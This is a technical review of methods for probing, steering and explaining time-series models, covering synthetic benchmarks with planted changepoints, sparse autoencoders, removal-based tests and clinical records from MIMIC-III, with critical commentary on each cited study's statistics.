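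Many pretrained models normalise their input internally, which may also remove information about the size of a level shift. If a model z-scores each series, shifts of 2 and 4 halfway through a series with noise of standard deviation 1 become 1.41 and 1.79. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) couldn't find where MOMENT distinguishes between amplitudes, and they suggest in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* that normalisation is the reason.

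### What the probes recover

Pandey and colleagues pooled each layer's activations into one vector per series and trained a linear probe to predict the generator's parameters, such as φ, Δ or τ. They measured the mean squared error on a held-out 20% of the series.

The probes recovered autoregression, trends and level shifts with fairly low error. Most concepts were recoverable by the second layer, with little improvement after that, but recovery of variance shifts and changepoint positions improved with depth. Frequencies and time-warping were hardest to recover. Chronos did better than MOMENT on every concept.

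Pandey and colleagues plot the errors but don't give numbers for τ or Δ, so the typical timing error in steps is unclear. Squared errors also depend on the parameter's units. Always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 833 for an onset spread evenly over 100 steps, but only 0.27 for a φ spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9. The errors therefore don't show which concept is easier unless they rescaled the parameters first.

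*Aionoscope* (Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero, 2026) avoids the problem by reporting R², the share of a parameter's variance that the probe explains. It tests 37 systems on series with one to three of 14 components, including level changes at known times. For most systems, it was easy to detect which components were present, but much harder to recover their parameters, such as timing, size and frequency. The best system had an average R² of 0.689 over 34 parameters, while simple statistics computed in windows of the raw series reached 0.27 to 0.53, depending on series length.

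Chemeris and colleagues averaged activations over the whole series, which they acknowledge can obscure timing. A probe on the activations at individual time steps might locate a changepoint much better.

### Two concepts in one series

Pandey and colleagues combined concepts in two ways. Functional composition adds two series together, optionally after z-scoring each. Structured composition puts a stretch of one series, v, in the middle of another, u:

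xₜ = uₜ for t < a

xₜ = vₜ + δ₁ for a ≤ t < b

xₜ = uₜ + δ₂ for t ≥ b

The first join, a, falls 20% to 40% of the way through the series, and the second, b, 60% to 80%. The offsets δ₁ and δ₂ make the pieces meet at the joins. A mask labels each step 0 if it comes from u and 1 if it comes from v.

These offsets can erase a planted changepoint. Suppose u contains a level shift that starts between a and b. The middle piece covers the jump, and δ₂ then subtracts Δ from everything after b. The shift no longer appears in the series, but the stored parameters still list it. If the onset is equally likely at every step, this happens in about 40% of series.

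The offsets can also create a changepoint. Each join matches two single noisy values, so the middle piece shifts up or down at random. With noise of standard deviation 1 in both series, this shift has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The mask labels the source concept correctly but doesn't record the shift.

The paper's abstract reports that probes do worse on combined concepts and attributes this to interference. The results section instead reports that adding the activation vectors for two separate concepts gives nearly the vector for their combination, with a cosine similarity close to 1 in most layers. The exception was a level shift combined with sine waves, where the sum was much further from the actual vector.

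A cosine near 1 is weak evidence here. Suppose all activation vectors share a component of length 10 and differ only by parts of length 1. Even if the combination's own part is orthogonal to the other two, the cosine is 0.99. Subtracting the average vector first would make the cosine informative. A stronger test could use the mask to check at each time step whether the activations reflect the concept present at that step. Pooling rules this out because it leaves one vector for the whole series.

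### Steering forecasts

Wiliński and colleagues used simpler series without noise: constants, rising and falling lines, and sine waves. For each layer and each patch (a block of neighbouring steps that MOMENT processes as one unit), they measured how well the activations separated two classes:

separation = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations in each class. The first and last patches were enough to distinguish rising from falling lines, but distinguishing a sine wave from a constant required the whole series. An earlier abstract on MOMENT, *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models*, reports that patterns are most distinguishable in the middle layers.

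They also steered the models, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They took the median activations for sine waves, subtracted those for constants, and added the difference S to the activations h for a constant series:

h ← h + λS

Steering along one direction made the output periodic, while other directions added a trend or both a trend and a wave. Steering worked only when applied to all patches, and the right strength λ was about 0.1 for Chronos and 1 for MOMENT. In a test on real heartbeats, steering made a classifier label all 30 normal recordings as abnormal.

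A probe only reads the activations, while steering changes them, so steering adds evidence that a direction can affect the output. But part of its success is unsurprising, because with λ = 1 steering turns the activations of a typical constant series into those of a typical sine wave at every layer, and the model would then probably produce a wave.

The best direction for reading a concept may also be the wrong one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the best directions for probing and steering language models differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better along directions close to the difference between class means. This is probably because a good probe also puts weight on activations that only cancel noise, much as a good model uses suppressors.

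### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct each input from a few entries in a large dictionary. Because few entries are active at once, each often corresponds to a recognisable pattern, and researchers can label entries or switch them off.

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos's activations and labelled the dictionary entries by their correlation with synthetic patterns. In the middle of the encoder, 1,024 of 8,192 entries were labelled "upward level shift", but fewer than ten were labelled "downward level shift". The imbalance suggests that the upward label partly captures something else, such as high values.

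Switching off 64 entries in that layer raised the forecast error on real data from 2.6 to 25.3. In the encoder's last layer, where many more entries had labels, it lowered the error from 3.6 to 2.7. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes. However, Mishra chose the 64 entries by their contribution to the reconstruction, not by their label, so the level-shift entries may not have caused the increase in error.

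Mishra also reports that switching off a single entry made forecasts worse in all 392 trials. In the largest batch, which tested 200 entries, the error rose by almost the same amount each time (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03). This increase probably comes from replacing the activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which happens whichever entry is switched off.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) fits an autoencoder to the input series and the model's outputs, so the method doesn't need access to activations. The paper uses two synthetic datasets with masks. In FreqShapes, the class depends on whether spikes point up or down and whether they recur every 10 or 17 steps. In SeqComb-UV, it depends on the order of short rising and falling stretches. The classifier in these tests appears to have been trained on the synthetic data, although the paper also applies the method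 to pretrained forecasters.

On FreqShapes, TimeSAE had an AUPRC of 0.741. Training the autoencoder only to reconstruct its input sparsely reduced this to 0.521. Most of the difference came from requiring that the classifier give the same prediction for the reconstruction as for the original. The paper gives the same AUPRC, and the same score on a perturbation test, for a real dataset of transformer temperatures, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

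Oublal and colleagues also made 200 changes to the planted factors, such as the spike shape, and compared each change's effect on the classifier with TimeSAE's estimate, finding a rank correlation of 0.94. They prove that TimeSAE orders two effects correctly if its error is less than half the gap between them, and they report that this condition holds on every dataset they checked. The condition can't hold for every pair of changes, because the rank correlation would then be 1.

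### Information that is available but not used

As with concept activation vectors, a successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, measured both availability and use in nine pretrained models. They generated pairs of series with the same noise but different values of one parameter, such as the slope of a trend, and compared the change in the forecast with the change the generator implies.

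Seven parameters and nine models gave 63 combinations. In 42 of them, the probe's correlation with the parameter was over 95% of what an ideal observer could achieve. But the median forecast response was 0.46, where 1 matches an ideal forecaster. For trends, three models had near-perfect probes, but their forecasts moved in the wrong direction.

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes also held the noise fixed in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). One of their generators reverses a trend at regular intervals, and both Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 failed suddenly on it. Models may also make poor use of the changepoints in their input. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) reports that giving a pretrained model information about the changepoint's position improved its forecasts without retraining.

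Control experiments can help distinguish information that a model uses from information that is only available in it. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) probed Toto, a model that forecasts computer-system measurements, and compared the probes with several baselines using F1 scores averaged over classes.

| | Sampling interval | Number of channels |
|---|---|---|
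| Probe on Toto's activations | 0.766 | 0.471 |
| Best model trained on the raw series | 0.633 | 0.961 |
| Probe on Toto with random weights | 0.547 | 0.250 |
| Probe on Toto with its layers reordered | 0.567 | 0.428 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.486 | 0.217 |

The sampling interval is easier to recover from the activations than from the raw series, and much of this advantage comes from the model's training. The raw series is far better for recovering the number of channels. In the level-shift example above, comparing the probe with the raw-series baseline would show whether it only measures the mean.

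To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, which none of these baselines does, Mavani and colleagues mixed in activations from series that were about to have a burst of extreme values. The probe's prediction of a burst rose as intended, but the forecasts didn't become consistently burstier than they did with activations from randomly chosen series. This is evidence that the model doesn't use that direction, although the random series weren't matched to the pre-burst series in any way.

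Steering experiments also need controls. *SteerCast* (2026) steers each forecast with a direction retrieved for that series. Using one average direction for every series still gave 60% of the improvement on one dataset and 27% on another, so some of the benefit didn't depend on matching the direction to the series.

Even precise steering doesn't show how a model normally produces its forecasts. Yang and colleagues calculated the change in activations that would produce the correct forecast, and applying it worked almost perfectly in all 63 combinations. But when they changed the parameter in the input, the activations moved in a nearly unrelated direction (median cosine 0.03).

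They didn't measure the forecast response to level shifts because they had no suitable reference. Their score ignores constant differences between forecasts, which are what a lasting level shift produces. A designer could test the response more simply by generating two series with the same noise and onset but with level shifts of 1 and 2. With enough steps after the onset, the second forecast should be about 1 higher throughout.

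## Taking the correct answer from the model instead of the data

Rawal and colleagues require that a change of model be able to change which explanation scores best, a property they call model relativism. A planted mask fails this requirement because it stays the same whichever model is being explained. If one network recognises a level shift from its first few steps and another from its last few, the same mask is still the correct answer for both.

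A benchmark that takes the correct answer from the model can still score explanations too loosely. For linear models, some benchmarks treat the coefficients as the correct importances but check only whether an explanation has the right order and signs. With two inputs, an explanation that ranks the first above the second and gives both positive signs gets full marks for a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01, which practically ignores the second input, and also for one with 0.99 and 0.98, which uses both about equally.

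### The defence from accuracy

Designers of planted tests can reply that a very accurate model has only what they planted to rely on. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) identifies the assumption behind this reply, that a network can't learn objects irrelevant to the classification. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example where the generator's importance scores disagree with the model's decision boundary.

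*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a test built on computer-drawn birds, offers a more careful version. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Hesse and colleagues argue only that an accurate model must use at least one set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species. They leave out misclassified images and compare each explanation with the sufficient set it matches best.

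There are usually several such sets. The 50 species are a random sample of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts. The chance that no other species shares a given bird's combination of beak, tail and wings is about 81%, so an accurate model could often ignore the eyes and feet.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Rawal and colleagues propose a measure, AXE, that needs neither a mask nor altered inputs. To score an explanation of one prediction, it:

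1. takes the n inputs that the explanation ranks highest;
2. finds the k data points most similar to the explained one, comparing only those inputs;
3. predicts the model's output from its outputs for these neighbours.

A good explanation makes this prediction accurate. For the diabetes prediction with four conflicting explanations, AXE with n = 4 and k = 5 scored SHAP at 1.0, integrated gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and the gradient at 0.4. This ranking is fragile because, with five neighbours, a single patient accounts for each difference of 0.2.

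A larger experiment used an attack published by other researchers. The models base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so these methods report a harmless attribute as the most important. Rawal and colleagues wrote some explanations that named the protected attribute and some that named the harmless one. AXE scored the true explanations higher on all ten models. A test that altered the most important input failed on three models, and one that altered the least important input failed on seven.

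The attack exploits methods that alter inputs, so it is an unusually hard case for perturbation tests. AXE also shares a weakness with the activation pattern, because it can give a high score to a step that the model doesn't use but that resembles one it does use. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE only on tables, so their results don't show how much this matters for time series.

### Writing the model by hand

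A designer who writes the model as a formula knows exactly which inputs it uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this for series with 50 channels and 50 steps. They chose some channels and steps at random and defined the output at step t as

f(X)ₜ = Σ xₜ,ᵢ² over the chosen channels i, if t is a chosen step

f(X)ₜ = 0 otherwise

Only a few channels matter in the rare-feature test, and only a few time steps matter in the rare-time test. The table shows the area under the precision curve (AUP) and the area under the recall curve (AUR), each averaged over ten repetitions.

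| | Rare feature: AUP | Rare feature: AUR | Rare time: AUP | Rare time: AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Permutation | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

All five methods highlighted the right inputs almost exclusively, which they rarely did on trained networks. As on State, the AUR reflects the size of the rescaled scores, though Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude from it that Dynamask identifies far more of the important inputs. For this formula, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each used input a score of x², which is exactly its contribution. The largest of a hundred or so squared normal values is typically about seven times the average, so the average rescaled score is about 1/7, or 0.14. Perfectly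 correct contributions would therefore get the low AUR in the table. Dynamask's size penalty again raises its AUR.

This formula is also very easy to explain. Each input contributes separately, and the output at a step depends on that step alone.

Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, wrote models that depend on whole windows of time. One random process generates a channel's values inside its window and another generates them outside it, so the window's edges are changepoints. The model summarises each relevant channel's window, for example by its maximum or average, and takes a weighted sum of the results. In the main comparison, five of ten channels were relevant and each series had 20 steps.

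The TIME method replaces a stretch of one channel with the same stretch from another series and measures how much the model's error rises. It then searches for the smallest window that accounts for nearly all of the rise. TIME found 92% of the relevant time steps, and 5% of the steps it reported were wrong. Permuting one step at a time found 82%, with 18% wrong, and LIME found 69%, with 31% wrong.

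However, even here the correct answer doesn't come entirely from the model. To make the models imperfect, Sood and Craven added the other five channels to the formula with a small weight, but still counted them as irrelevant. Those channels change the output but don't help it match the label. TIME measures error, so it ignores them as intended. LIME measures the output, so it may lose points for reporting a real influence. The design also suits TIME because each channel has a single unbroken window at the same place in every series.

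### Removing a part and measuring the change

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep a trained model and calculate the correct answer from its behaviour. If f(x) is the model's output for the full input, the importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

They adapted this approach from FunnyBirds. To get time series, they:

1. turn each bird into a silhouette;
2. trace its outline and record each point's distance from the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps;
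3. remove a part, such as the wings, from the picture and trace the outline again, measuring from the original centre;
4. run the classifier on both series and assign the change in output to every step that belongs to the part.

The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered series are familiar to the classifier. This is an advantage over replacing steps with zeros.

The third step may have a flaw. If removing a wing replaces 200 outline points with 60, every later point moves 140 steps earlier. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that using the same centre keeps each step at the same place on the bird, but a shared centre only keeps the distances comparable. Unless they also realigned the outlines, the measured importance of the wing includes the effect of this shift.

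Four methods were tested. RISE repeatedly hides random stretches of the series and gives a time step a high score if the model's output tends to be high when that step is visible. LIME fits a linear model to the model's outputs for altered copies of the series. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for single steps, and two variants of T-SHAP estimate them for longer stretches. Similarity measures the overlap between the explanation and the correct importances, where 1 is perfect. Divergence measures the mismatch between them, where 0 is perfect.

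| | Similarity | AUC | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| T-SHAP Window | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
| T-SHAP ROI | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

The comparison lacks a baseline. If the correct importance were spread evenly over half the steps, an explanation that gave every step the same score would have a similarity of 0.5 and a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. RISE would score only slightly better than this on similarity and worse on divergence. The AUC, for which chance is 0.5, is better evidence that RISE and LIME located some of the important parts. T-SHAP's AUC was no better than chance. KernelSHAP's tiny similarity suggests that it put nearly all its weight on a few steps.

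### What a weak classifier does to the test

The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63, against 0.89 for a network given the silhouettes as images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the change in output is well defined even if the model is inaccurate. They are right, and 0.63 is also far above what guessing would achieve with 47 species.

But low accuracy can still make the correct answer noisy. Suppose that for one bird, removing the tail lowers the species' probability from 0.40 to 0.00 and removing the beak lowers it to 0.20. For another bird, the classifier is unsure, and the same removals lower the probability from 0.010 to 0.000 and 0.005. The similarity measure compares only relative importances, so the correct answer for both birds is two thirds for the tail and one third for the beak. However, the second bird's differences may be only random error in the classifier. Reporting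 confident and unsure predictions separately would show how much this noise affects the results.

### When either pattern is enough, and when both are needed

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually. This assumption fails for two simple models. Suppose a series contains a level shift in one channel (A) and a spike in another (B). An OR model outputs 1 if it detects at least one of them, and an AND model outputs 1 only if it detects both.

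| | OR model: A | OR model: B | AND model: A | AND model: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one pattern from the full series | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add one pattern to an empty series | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Removing A from the OR model's input leaves B, so the output stays at 1 and A gets a score of zero. B gets zero for the same reason. An explanation that highlighted both patterns would therefore count as wrong, even though removing both would change the output from 1 to 0.

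With the AND model, removing either pattern changes the output by 1. The two importances add up to 2, which is twice the actual change. If the researcher rescales them to add up to 1, each pattern gets one half.

The Shapley value averages over the two orders of adding the patterns. In the OR model, the pattern added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. In the AND model, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output by 1. Each pattern comes first in one of the two orders, so it gets one half in both models. Shapley values therefore give credit to both redundant patterns, but they are the same for two models that behave differently when one pattern disappears.

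All three rows of the table describe the models correctly, so a benchmark that uses one row as the correct answer will penalise methods that calculate another. With only two patterns, a designer can avoid choosing a row by reporting the output for all four combinations. For five bird parts, this would take 32 runs per bird.

Redundancy is common in the bird data. In the original colour version, 21 other combinations differ from a given species in exactly one part, and there is about a 67% chance that none of them is among the other 49 species. A perfect classifier would still recognise such a species with any one part removed, so every removal-based importance would be zero. Outlines probably distinguish fewer variants, which would lower the 67%. A classifier with an F1 of 0.63 is also less certain than a perfect one, so removing one part is more likely to change its output, and the test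 may be more informative as a result.

### Methods that resemble the test

Rawal and colleagues also object that tests based on altered inputs favour explanation methods that alter inputs in the same way. For example, if a test measures how well the importance scores predict the model's output for artificial points near the explained one, the best possible scores are by definition the ones fitted to those points, which is roughly what LIME calculates.

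Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' test on tables shows this effect. Each of three inputs takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and an input's correct importance is the change in output when its value drops by one step. This is almost the definition of the gradient, and the gradient had a similarity of 0.980. The next best method scored 0.784, and integrated gradients scored 0.642. On silhouettes, where the test removes whole parts, the gradient scored 0.378, about the same as most other methods.

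Occluding whole parts would have the same advantage in the time-series test, but it wasn't tested. All four methods tested alter the input, so RISE's lead isn't evidence that such methods work better on time series than gradients do. RISE also doesn't calculate quite the same thing as the removal test, because it hides many stretches at once. If it hid each pattern half the time, the OR model's average output would be 1 when A was visible and 0.75 when a background step was visible. RISE would therefore highlight A, while the removal test gives A a score of zero.

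### Outlines have no changepoint

A bird's outline is a closed curve, so its starting point is arbitrary. No process generates each step from the one before, and no change begins at a particular step. The results therefore show how well a method finds the right segment, but not whether it can identify when a change happens. Every step in a part also has the same correct importance, so an explanation that highlights only the tip of a wing scores lower even if it is faithful to the model.

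The removal approach would suit series with real changepoints. If the generator adds a pattern to a background, as Baer and colleagues' does, the designer can subtract the pattern and recover the background exactly. For a lasting level shift, the designer could also delay the onset one step at a time and record how the output changes. If the training data contained onsets at many steps, each altered series would be one the generator could have produced. A model with plenty of other evidence would hardly respond to a small delay, so the designer would need to try long delays too.

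### Planted causes in forecasting

A benchmark from July 2026 avoids altering inputs when it scores explanations. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, generated series with four channels and 96 steps, from which a model forecasts the next 24. Each channel has its own level and scale, a cycle that repeats every 24 steps, and background waves that don't continue into the future. With probability 0.5, it also contains an event that affects the future values, and the mask marks the event's steps. There are three versions:

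- In the pulse version, the event is a bump lasting six steps.
- In the trend version, it is a ramp lasting 24 steps.
- In the decoy version, it is a bump, and a weaker, noisier copy appears elsewhere in the same channel. The mask leaves out the copy.

Zheng and colleagues' forecaster, IB-Forecast, first removes the level, scale and cycle. It then opens or closes a gate for each short block of steps in each channel. It treats blocks with closed gates as having followed the expected pattern, and the gates serve as the explanation. PatchDecomp, another forecaster, splits its forecast into contributions from each block. The other methods in the table explain IB-Forecast.

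| AUROC | Pulse | Decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 |

The gates lead in all three versions, but they often open for extra blocks around the event. On pulses, their AUP was 0.471, compared with 0.711 for occlusion. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores on trends partly to the mask, which marks 24 steps. Future values depend on the ramp's total rise, so a model needs less evidence than those steps contain.

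The decoy results show that the objection to planted masks still applies. The setting β controls how strongly training discourages open gates. With β at 0.1, the gates' AUROC on decoys was 0.85 to 0.88, but with β at 0.02 it was 0.09 to 0.36, because the model used the decoy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the training objective controls whether the model excludes spurious evidence. That is a reasonable conclusion about the forecaster, but the low score is misleading as a test of explanations, because the gates scored below chance for correctly showing that the model used the decoy.

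The mask is also the same for PatchDecomp, which may use different inputs. PatchDecomp reads the whole window, and its squared error on pulses was about half that of IB-Forecast (0.16 against 0.30). In the decoy version, the bump and its copy are both noisy records of one event, so the most accurate forecast would probably use both.

A designer could instead score occlusion and the other methods against IB-Forecast's gates, which would take the correct answer from the model without removing anything. But the gates don't show every influence on the forecast. The network that sets them takes all the blocks as input, so a change in a closed block can open or close the gates of other blocks. The level and scale also depend on every step in the window.

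## From synthetic series to hospital records and other real data

Mincu and colleagues also applied their concept method to MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records. They used records from 47,296 adult patients, divided into one-hour steps, with 70,770 channels, most of them empty at any given step. A recurrent network predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours. The network had an AUROC of 0.798 and an AUPRC of 0.491, compared with 0.927 and 0.851 for the network trained on synthetic data.

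### Concepts defined by rules

Without planted onsets, the researchers had to choose examples of each concept by rules.

| Concept | Patients with the concept | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidney function, then stage 2 injury | No recorded injury and at least one normal creatinine test |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | Normal function, then such a drug, then injury | Normal function, then injury, with no such drug before it |
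| Antibiotics | Normal function, then an antibiotic, then injury | Normal function, then injury, with no antibiotic before it |
| Sex | Women who developed injury | Men who developed injury |

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The first concept is deliberately close to the label, as a sanity check. Antibiotics are a proxy for bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis and then to kidney injury. Sex is not one of the network's inputs, so the network would have to infer it.

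To limit confounding, Mincu and colleagues matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to the injury, and death in hospital. They standardised these values and measured the difference between two patients as the sum of the absolute differences. They then used the Munkres algorithm to find the matching with the smallest total difference across all pairs. Suppose patient A differs from control P by 0.5 and from control Q by 0.6, while patient B differs from P by 0.6 and from Q by 2.0. Pairing A with its closest control would leave B with Q, for a total of 2.5. The algorithm instead pairs A with Q and B with P, for a total of 1.2.

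The onset in hospital records is the time of a recorded event, which usually comes after the condition has started. Stage 2 kidney injury means that creatinine has at least doubled, so the injury was already under way. If staff test creatinine once a day, the record will also lag the doubling by 12 hours on average. An antibiotic order shows when a doctor suspected an infection, which may be long after it began.

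The windows differ for the same reason. The synthetic window runs forward from the onset, whereas the main hospital window covers the 24 hours before the recorded injury, when the concept would count as absent under the synthetic rules.

### Hospital results beside the synthetic ones

The table shows how accurately a linear classifier separated the groups on held-out time steps, in per cent, using the window strategy.

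| Concept | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁, synthetic | 89.0 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| C₂, synthetic | 91.8 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| Kidney injury | 88.5 | 82.0 | 76.2 |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | 79.6 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| Antibiotics | 61.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Sex | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.6 |

Accuracy for kidney injury falls with depth, although it rose slightly on the synthetic data. The last layer's accuracy of 76% may reflect little beyond the network's own forecast. If forecast scores are normally distributed, the forecast's AUROC of 0.798 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 72%, which is not far below 76%. The first layer contains more information than the forecast, perhaps because it stays closer to the latest blood tests.

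The figures for anti-inflammatory drugs are probably too favourable, again because held-out steps may come from the same series as the training steps. Accuracy across all steps from new patients was only about 55% to 65%.

The end-point strategy, which trains the classifier only on activations at the moment of injury, failed most strikingly. It reached 81% to 91% on held-out examples of that moment but only about 30% across all time steps of new patients with kidney injury. The difference strategy fell to about 40%. Mincu and colleagues suggest that both strategies overfit to one time step.

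The scoring may partly explain this result. Because nobody knows when the condition was present, the researchers labelled every step of these patients' series as positive, including the steps when the kidneys still worked normally. If a patient stayed for 100 hours and the injury began at hour 71, a perfect detector of kidney injury would be scored as correct at only 30% of the steps. A classifier that recognised a permanent trait, such as a chronic illness, could score 100%. A low score here could therefore reflect either overfitting or correct timing. On the synthetic data, the researchers knew which steps were positive, and the end-point strategy was 83% to 93% accurate over whole series.

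The presence score has the same problem. In one patient, it started to rise about 48 hours before the recorded stage 2 injury. That would be an error of 48 steps if the onset had been planted, but in a real record the early rise could be an early sign of injury, the true start of the injury, or the network's forecast.

For sex, no strategy gave a significant result. Mincu and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the network ignores sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the window badly chosen. The test was also small, with 500 time steps per group at about ten per patient, or roughly 50 women and 50 men. If the steps from one patient are nearly identical, the accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would usually go undetected.

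### What the generator left out

The synthetic concept looks the same at every step after its onset, so a classifier trained on one of those steps works on the others. The early signs of an illness, however, may differ from its late ones. The synthetic test was therefore unlikely to expose a strategy that fits only one stage.

The two synthetic concepts are also independent, whereas one clinical concept can be a proxy for another. The anti-inflammatory vector's presence score rose before the kidney injury, but it reached similar levels in control patients who had never received the drug, so the vector may partly represent approaching injury or general decline.

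The antibiotics concept is even harder to interpret. It influenced the network's predictions, which fits the idea that the network recognises infection. But several drugs on the list, including vancomycin, gentamicin and colistin, can themselves damage the kidneys. The list also contains four tuberculosis drugs, as well as cefazolin, which surgeons often give to prevent infection. (The text counts 18 drugs, but the printed list has 36.)

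In the generator, the concept directly causes both the pattern and the label, and nobody reacts to it. In a hospital, doctors who suspect an illness order tests and start treatment, so the network can learn to predict the illness from those tests and treatments. Of the 15 channels that occlusion ranked highest, 14 only record whether an entry was present, and three of those concern dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. The gradient's top 15 shared little with this list apart from creatinine.

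Irregular measurement makes this worse. Every synthetic channel has a value at every step, but in the records a blood test may appear once a day, or every few hours if the patient deteriorates. A concept vector could therefore encode how closely staff were watching the patient. Mincu and colleagues didn't match patients on the number of measurements, but that check would be easy to add.

### Removing observations when there is no mask

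Researchers who test attribution methods on hospital records usually remove the observations that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. *What went wrong and when?*, which introduced FIT, did this for two networks trained on MIMIC-III. One predicted death within 48 hours, and the other predicted interventions such as breathing support. The researchers removed either all observations with scores above the 95th percentile or the 50 highest-scoring observations in each series, then measured how much the network's AUROC fell.

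The tests on hospital records removed a value by replacing it with the previous measurement, which favours explanations that mark changes. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80, 80, 120, 120 and 120. Removing the third value changes it from 120 to 80, but removing the fifth leaves it at 120. An explanation that correctly marks the latest value as the one the model relies on would therefore appear to be wrong. The test with 50 observations also used patients selected because their predictions changed a lot, which favours FIT because FIT gives high scores where the prediction changes.

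A fall in AUROC measures how much accuracy the network loses, which can differ from how much its predictions change. If the network relies on a misleading value, removing that value makes it more accurate, so an explanation that finds the value scores worse. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided this by comparing the network's new predictions with its original ones. They replaced the highest-ranked observations with the channel's average over the 48 hours, and replacing those chosen by Dynamask changed the predictions most. However, Dynamask also averages values over time, so the test resembles the method.

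Other researchers got much weaker results for Dynamask. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tested five models on MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV. They compared three kinds of removal, each of which asks something different:

- Deleting an observation also removes the fact that staff took the measurement.
- Replacing it with the median over all patients keeps that fact but removes the patient's own level.
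- Replacing it with the same patient's nearest measurement in time keeps the approximate level and removes only short-term change.

They used the last kind for their main results because they considered it the most realistic. They also checked whether each explanation highlighted clinically severe values, as defined by SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. The table averages their results over the five models.

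| | Change in prediction after removal | Match with severe values (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues' method | 0.064 | 0.584 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.057 | 0.593 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.052 | 0.570 |
| WinIT | 0.027 | 0.597 |
| Dynamask | 0.025 | 0.499 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.502 |

WinIT matched the severe values best but was far behind on the removal test. These results are compatible, because a faithful explanation of a low-risk prediction may highlight normal values. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) uses a similar clinical reference. It compares explanations from 13 gradient-based methods on heart recordings with the regions that diagnostic guidelines name for four heart conditions. Its framework is meant for judging both explanation methods and models, but when an explanation misses the diagnostic region, the comparison can't show whether the method or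 the model is at fault.

Removal tests may also reveal little about timing. Yeo and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder that learns time windows for each dictionary entry, so nobody has to supply an onset. Taking out these windows hardly changed the removal score, while taking out the part that selects channels cut it by 58% to 75%. An explanation can therefore score well on these tests mostly by choosing the right channels.

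Even an exact explanation can get a low score. Zheng and colleagues tested forecasting models on real data by measuring how much the forecast shifts when the selected inputs are removed, then subtracting the shift when only those inputs are kept. Both shifts are scaled so that removing every input gives a shift of 1. One of the forecasters, DLinear, is a weighted sum of past values, so its weights give an exact explanation. That explanation scored 0.39 on one dataset and 0.84 on another, because DLinear's forecasts on the first dataset depended on many more inputs than the test allowed the explanation to select.

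If removing the values an explanation highlights shifts the model's output much more than removing random values does, that is good evidence that the model responds to the highlighted values, provided that the replacements don't disturb it. This result doesn't show that the explanation found everything the model used, or what condition the highlighted values represent.

### Planting patterns in real series

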